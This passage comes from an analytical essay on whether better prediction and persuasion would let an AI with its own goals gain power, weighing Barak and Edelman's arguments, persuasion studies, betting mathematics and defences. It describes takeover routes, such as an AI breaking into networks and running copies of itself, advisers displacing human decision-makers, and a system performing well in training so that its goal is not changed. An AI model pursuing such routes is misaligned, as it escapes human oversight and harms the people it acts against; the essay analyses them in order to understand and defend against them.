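The participants were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger. Outside a study, few people will give a stranger 14 minutes to change their mind, and those who refuse may be harder to persuade. Friends, doctors and experienced politicians might do better than the humans in these experiments. Canvassers who meet people face to face might too, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video added little to persuasion.

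### Self-interest and resistance

These experiments barely test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Participants gave up at most £1, whereas a minister who resigns loses her career. Someone who cares about children may also see giving up the money as serving their own aims.

People who act against their interests have often been misled about what those interests are, as scam victims are. The study gives more cause for concern here, because the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. However, participants had little reason to check the claims, since believing a false one about policy had no consequences for them. Someone about to hand over her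 savings might look the claims up or ask a friend.

The participants also hadn't been warned that their partner might be trying to harm them, or even that it might be an AI. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so knowledge helped people resist a little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, but a label is a much weaker warning than knowing that the writer works for one's opponents.

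Each participant in the experiments also heard from only one persuader, and nobody argued the other side before the second rating. A minister under pressure to resign would also hear from colleagues who wanted her to stay, and they could use AI to prepare their arguments. If both sides have equally persuasive systems, their efforts may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the systems could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

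A closer test would give each participant a sum worth keeping, perhaps £100, and ask the persuader to convince them to give it up with no benefit to themselves or any cause they support. The researchers could warn half the participants what the persuader wanted, and let some of them consult an adviser before deciding. If AI still did much better than skilled human persuaders against people who had both the warning and the adviser, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

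## How much strategic power better prediction would give

A system that predicts people better than any human can might still gain little power from it if its opponents also have good AI. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make this point central to a 2022 essay against the fear that an AI with its own goals could take control of the world. They accept, for the sake of argument, that such an AI will exist and will far outperform today's humans in many fields, but they doubt that it would beat the humans of its own time, who would have good AI too.

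### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. Increasing a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently judge the strategy until the company has tried it.

They expect AI's greatest advantages to be in short-term work. They argue that extra skill or computing power helps less the further ahead a forecaster looks, and not at all beyond the forecast horizon. They cite Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters. He advises forecasters to focus on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but on which some method can still beat guessing.

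By the time a dangerous long-term AI exists, people will also have short-term AI to write code, find security holes and simulate the effects of decisions. Barak and Edelman therefore compare the long-term AI with humans who use short-term AI. To take over, AIs with long-term goals would have to be far more useful than short-term ones in several important fields. Otherwise, a country that used only short-term AI could keep up.

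Barak and Edelman compare two firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can justify a suggestion by its measurable effects, for instance that selling a product at a loss will increase the firm's market share. An AI chief executive's strategy might have no short explanation, and might work only if the board followed it blindly for years. They think the world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be worth much. In their view, an AI engineer may well dominate a human engineer who works without AI, but an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

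*AI will change the world but won’t take it over by playing* is also sceptical about manipulation. It compares manipulation to persuading a dog to part with a bone, where being much cleverer than the dog doesn't help much. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that a person is clearly better at this than another dog would be. A person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more.

### Test scores of Swedish leaders

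The Swedish data that AI Impacts questioned come from cognitive tests that men took on entering the army.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
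| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the mean. They find it implausible that companies in general are overlooking cleverer candidates, because heads of the largest firms earn three times as much as doctors.

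The table also contains evidence against them. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, and the heads of the largest firms score almost as high as lawyers. If intelligence mattered less for decisions that involve more people and longer periods, we would expect scores to fall as firms get larger. The division into long-term and short-term jobs is debatable too. A reader of Barak's blog pointed out that scientists can follow a plan for decades, while many companies focus mainly on the next quarter. The reader's example was Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Perelman eventually completed.

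AI Impacts and one of the LessWrong comments both point out that leaders also need other qualities, which would lower their average intelligence score. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on twelve unrelated qualities, including intelligence, and boards choose people whose combined score is three standard deviations above average. Those people will average only 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, much like the heads of large Swedish firms, even though extra intelligence always helps in this example.

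The example also gives Barak and Edelman some support. A machine ten standard deviations above the human mean in intelligence, but average in the other eleven qualities, would have a total of 10/√12, or about 2.9, slightly below that of the human chief executives. The Swedish scores can't show whether a real machine would be average at judging character or winning trust, and they cover only the human range.

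### Learning from long tasks

Barak and Edelman's other reason to expect AI systems to be weak long-term strategists is that long tasks are hard to train on. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes the ones that lead to a reward more likely. If the reward comes only at the end of a task and any step can lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward to learn from falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 20% risk of a dead end at each step, only about one attempt in 70,000 gets through fifty steps.

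The outcome depends heavily on how competent the system is when this training starts. If the risk of failure at each step is 1%, about 60% of attempts get through all fifty steps. A language model that has already learned from text how people write software starts much closer to that figure than a system that acts at random. Developers can also reward partial progress, such as a program that passes some of its tests.

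Fading signals don't seem to have stopped progress on long technical tasks. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

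But these are mostly software tasks with a fixed goal, and no opponent is trying to make the model fail. A model that can write code for 16 hours might still misjudge how a minister will react to a threat. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a plan. If a plan needed ten such tasks in a row and nobody repaired the failures, it would succeed about once in a thousand tries. METR's results therefore weaken Barak and Edelman's argument about training but hardly affect their argument about predicting people.

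They also doubt that training on short-term results would produce long-term goals. GPT-3, an early language model, could have made its later words easy to predict by writing "blah" over and over, after a few bad predictions at the start. It didn't, because its training scored each word separately. One of the LessWrong comments replies that a system that somehow acquired a long-term goal would have a reason to do well in training, since that would keep training from changing the goal. Good short-term results can't rule out such a goal or show how likely it is.

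### Power without long-range prediction

Three of Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" are hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Barak and Edelman see these as jobs for engineers, scientists and middle managers, who generally don't lead companies or countries. But an AI with its own goals wouldn't have to use its engineering skill for an employer. Another LessWrong comment argues that a superintelligence with no advantage in long-range planning would choose short, simple plans instead. For example, it could break into computer networks and run itself on as many machines as possible, which mostly requires predicting software.

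Speed and numbers can also replace foresight. A system that works a hundred times faster than its opponents can wait for them to act and respond before they act again. A thousand copies of the system could each deal with a different official.

Barak and Edelman answer that humans would have fast AI engineers too, but that depends on those engineers doing what people want. One commenter imagines both sides having a copy of ChatGPT, and points out that people often can't get it to do what they ask. Another wonders how easily an AI that advises a human could become the one making the decisions. If the adviser is nearly always right, executives who overrule it will be outcompeted by those who don't, and eventually the humans will only be approving the AI's decisions.

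Commenting on LessWrong as benedelman, Edelman wrote that coordination and the threat of mutual destruction, which restrain human rivals, could also stop an AI with bad goals, but only if the AI were not significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries. People who fear a takeover mostly expect that the AI would be significantly more capable.

A commenter on Barak's blog objects that an AI needs only one plan that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to explain why no such plan exists. The commenter underestimates how hard it is to recognise a good plan. Suppose a system considers 1,000 plans that each have a 5% chance of success, and its estimates are typically wrong by 10 percentage points. The plan it rates highest will appear to have about a 37% chance, but its actual chance will still be 5%. Searching through plans helps only if some are better than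 others and the system can predict which.

Trying many plans works better, provided that failures do the planner little harm. If fifty independent attempts each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed. A hacker who leaves no trace might make that many attempts, but someone planning a coup can't.

### Is human skill close to the limit?

Barak and Edelman think AI will gain little at long range. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, saying human forecasters are already close to the lowest possible error even at shorter range. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against Narayanan and Kapoor. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast.

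Narayanan and Kapoor say that intelligence is poorly defined and can't be measured on a single scale, and that people should ask about power instead. The AI Futures Project answers with a joke from a 2017 paper, which uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too, since a long, thin snake is bigger than a person in one way and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The joke is a good reply to anyone who calls superintelligence meaningless, but it doesn't show how much power extra intelligence brings, which was Davis's question in his elephant and mouse example.

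The group agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. Humans did not evolve to get good Brier scores. There is also no single human level, since the best forecaster in a city of a million will usually beat the best in a village of a hundred. The group adds that the apparent limit has moved over time, from professional pundits in 1980 to individual superforecasters in 2010 and teams of superforecasters without software in 2020. It concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the remaining room for improvement may be small.

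Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this doesn't address their claim. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't give a decisive advantage to whoever can do the most computation, so expert teams with fairly simple tools can forecast almost as well as possible. They never thought biology fixed human ability. Better polling and training lower the error that forecasters can reach, and new tools, including AI, can help both sides of the comparison.

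The history of forecasting fits both views, because people made all those improvements using better methods and tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as human ability. Strategic power depends more on the gap between the two sides' forecasting than on how good either becomes. If everyone's forecasts improve together, nobody gains an advantage. A planner would gain one if it had a much better system than its opponents, or if they were slow to use theirs.

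The AI Futures Project expects a large gap for a different reason. It thinks AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make today's estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI are outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Forecasting scores and persuasion experiments can't settle this disagreement.

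### How small advantages add up

Even a small advantage at short range could become large if it kept accumulating. On LessWrong, Vanessa Kosoy accuses Barak and Edelman of misapplying chaos theory. Chaotic systems such as the weather keep returning to the same range of states, but wealth and technology have grown for a long time and are still far from their limits. Someone who gains money or knowledge this year will usually still have it next year, even if nobody can predict next year's events.

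Betting shows how quickly this can work. Suppose a gambler makes repeated bets at even odds, so that she either wins or loses her stake, and she wins 55% of them. If she always stakes a fraction $f$ of her money, its typical growth rate per bet is

$$g = 0.55\ln(1+f) + 0.45\ln(1-f)$$

The best fraction to bet, which gamblers call the Kelly stake, is her chance of winning minus her chance of losing, or 10%. Her money then grows at a rate $g$ of about 0.5% per bet. After 1,000 independent bets, the median result is $e^{1000g}$, or about 150 times what she started with. She still has about a 6% chance of ending up with less than she started with.

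This growth is easily lost. If rivals reduce her success rate to 52.5%, she can typically multiply her money by 3.5 at best. If she keeps the 55% but stakes 20% of her money on each bet, she will typically end with slightly less than she began with. If the bets come in ten blocks of 100, with all the bets in a block winning or losing together, and she risks 10% of her money on each block, she has in effect made only ten bets and is almost as likely to finish behind as ahead.

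### From $35 to $1.94 million

Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to bet on Kalshi, an American prediction market, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The Hindustan Times reports that he turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, which is much more than a 150-fold return and the sixth-best in Kalshi's history.

That is a 55,000-fold increase, but it may not have required extraordinary foresight. A gambler who won 55% of even-odds bets and staked the ideal amount each time would typically need about 2,200 independent bets to match it, or roughly ten a day for seven months. Real bets have varying odds and tie up money until they resolve, so this calculation is not a reconstruction of what Summer did. Luck may also have contributed to his result, which attracted attention because it was so unusual.

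When Astral Codex Ten asked the developer whether he could do it again, he said no. The same growth from $1.94 million would have taken him past $100 billion, and Kalshi has a limited amount of easy money. His AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs had begun to compete with him for what was left. A trader who spots a wrong price can often bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects itself, which matters much more to someone with $1 million than to someone with $35. FutureSearch began with $100,000 on Kalshi in June 2026 and had gained 6% by September.

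A better forecaster can grow very quickly from almost nothing, then slow down as fewer of others' mistakes are left to exploit and others copy it. Political influence might grow in a similar way, though nobody has measured this.

### Why politics offers fewer bets

A gambler can make 1,000 bets in a few months, but a campaign to repeal a law may have only a handful of decisive moments. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, the result of ten bets still depends mostly on luck. Political events are also linked, so one surprise can hurt several parts of a plan. If the governing party unexpectedly unites behind the law, the campaign becomes less likely to persuade the minister, her successor or parliament.

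Stakes are hard to adjust too. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule never risks everything on one bet, but a coup can't be scaled down in the same way. Someone who wins 55% of the time but must stake everything each round has about a 1 in 400 chance of surviving ten rounds.

People also respond to being beaten, unlike a coin that a gambler bets on. A government that loses one vote to an AI's manoeuvre will investigate, warn its allies and perhaps cut off the AI's access.

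Some political and military activity resembles trading on Kalshi, because it offers many small chances to gain. A campaign can test thousands of advertisements and keep the ones that work, a lobbyist can follow hundreds of minor bills that few people read, and a military hacker can probe many networks. Opponents may not notice the gains until they have added up. A patient AI planner would probably look for gains like these before it tried something as ambitious as bringing down a minister.

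### What opponents can do

The most direct defence is to use similar AI. In the betting example, halving the gambler's edge over 50% cut her typical growth from 150-fold to 3.5-fold. The defence fails if the other side has a much better system. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other co-founder, told Hürriyet Daily News that he was a little scared that Russia or China might have one. It also fails if defenders can't act on the advice in time. And if they follow the advice of a widely available model, the planner can predict their decisions more easily by asking it the same questions.

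The defenders' AI might also work against them. The AI Futures Project compares this to the CIA, which has to worry about Russian spies on its staff even if its computer security is good. An AI that is a copy of the planner, or shares its goals, would be a dangerous adviser.

Keeping secrets denies a planner facts that it can't make up for by thinking harder. But secrecy is difficult when many people have to know a plan, and preparations can reveal the plan. Secrecy can also prevent defenders from cooperating, since the minister's ten colleagues may hide their intentions from each other as well as from the planner.

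The minimax guarantee implies that choosing at random limits losses even against a planner who knows everything about its opponents. Suppose guards can protect only one of two power stations each night, and an attack would do 3 units of damage at the first station or 1 at the second if it were unguarded. If they always guard the first, an attacker who predicts this will hit the second and do 1 unit of damage. If they toss a coin, the attacker will hit the first and do 1.5 units on average. If they guard the first on a random 75% of nights, the average damage is 0.75 units whichever station the attacker chooses.

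Even then, the guards lose 0.75, because randomising removes only the attacker's advantage from prediction. Many decisions also can't be made at random. A minister could toss a coin to choose the day of an announcement, but a court has to give reasons for its rulings and treat similar cases alike.

Deception goes further by making the planner's forecasts wrong. If the minister knows that a system is reading her messages, she can write as though she were about to resign, so that it wastes months courting a successor. This fails if the system can check her messages against another source, such as her bank records or a conversation between her friends. Her colleagues may also believe the messages and stop defending her.

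Defenders can also try to remove every weakness the planner could exploit. Barak and Edelman suggest that short-term AI could help engineers write far more software with mathematical proofs of its security, which would also protect against human criminals. Such proofs cover only what the engineers modelled, so they don't stop someone from talking an employee into handing over a password.

Finally, defenders can make sure that no single defeat is irreversible by keeping backups, requiring several people to approve dangerous orders, and dividing power between institutions. The planner then has to win repeatedly, and each attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice it.

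However, limiting losses doesn't help if the defenders only delay. Suppose the loser of each round gives one unit of strength to the winner until one side has none left, and the planner wins 55% of rounds. If both sides start with one unit, the planner wins the contest 55% of the time. If both start with ten, it wins 88% of the time, because a small advantage adds up over more rounds. The defenders have to use the extra rounds to remove the advantage, either by finding out how the planner predicts them or by shutting the planner down. They are much safer if they start far ahead. A planner with one unit against their nineteen wins only about 19% of the time.
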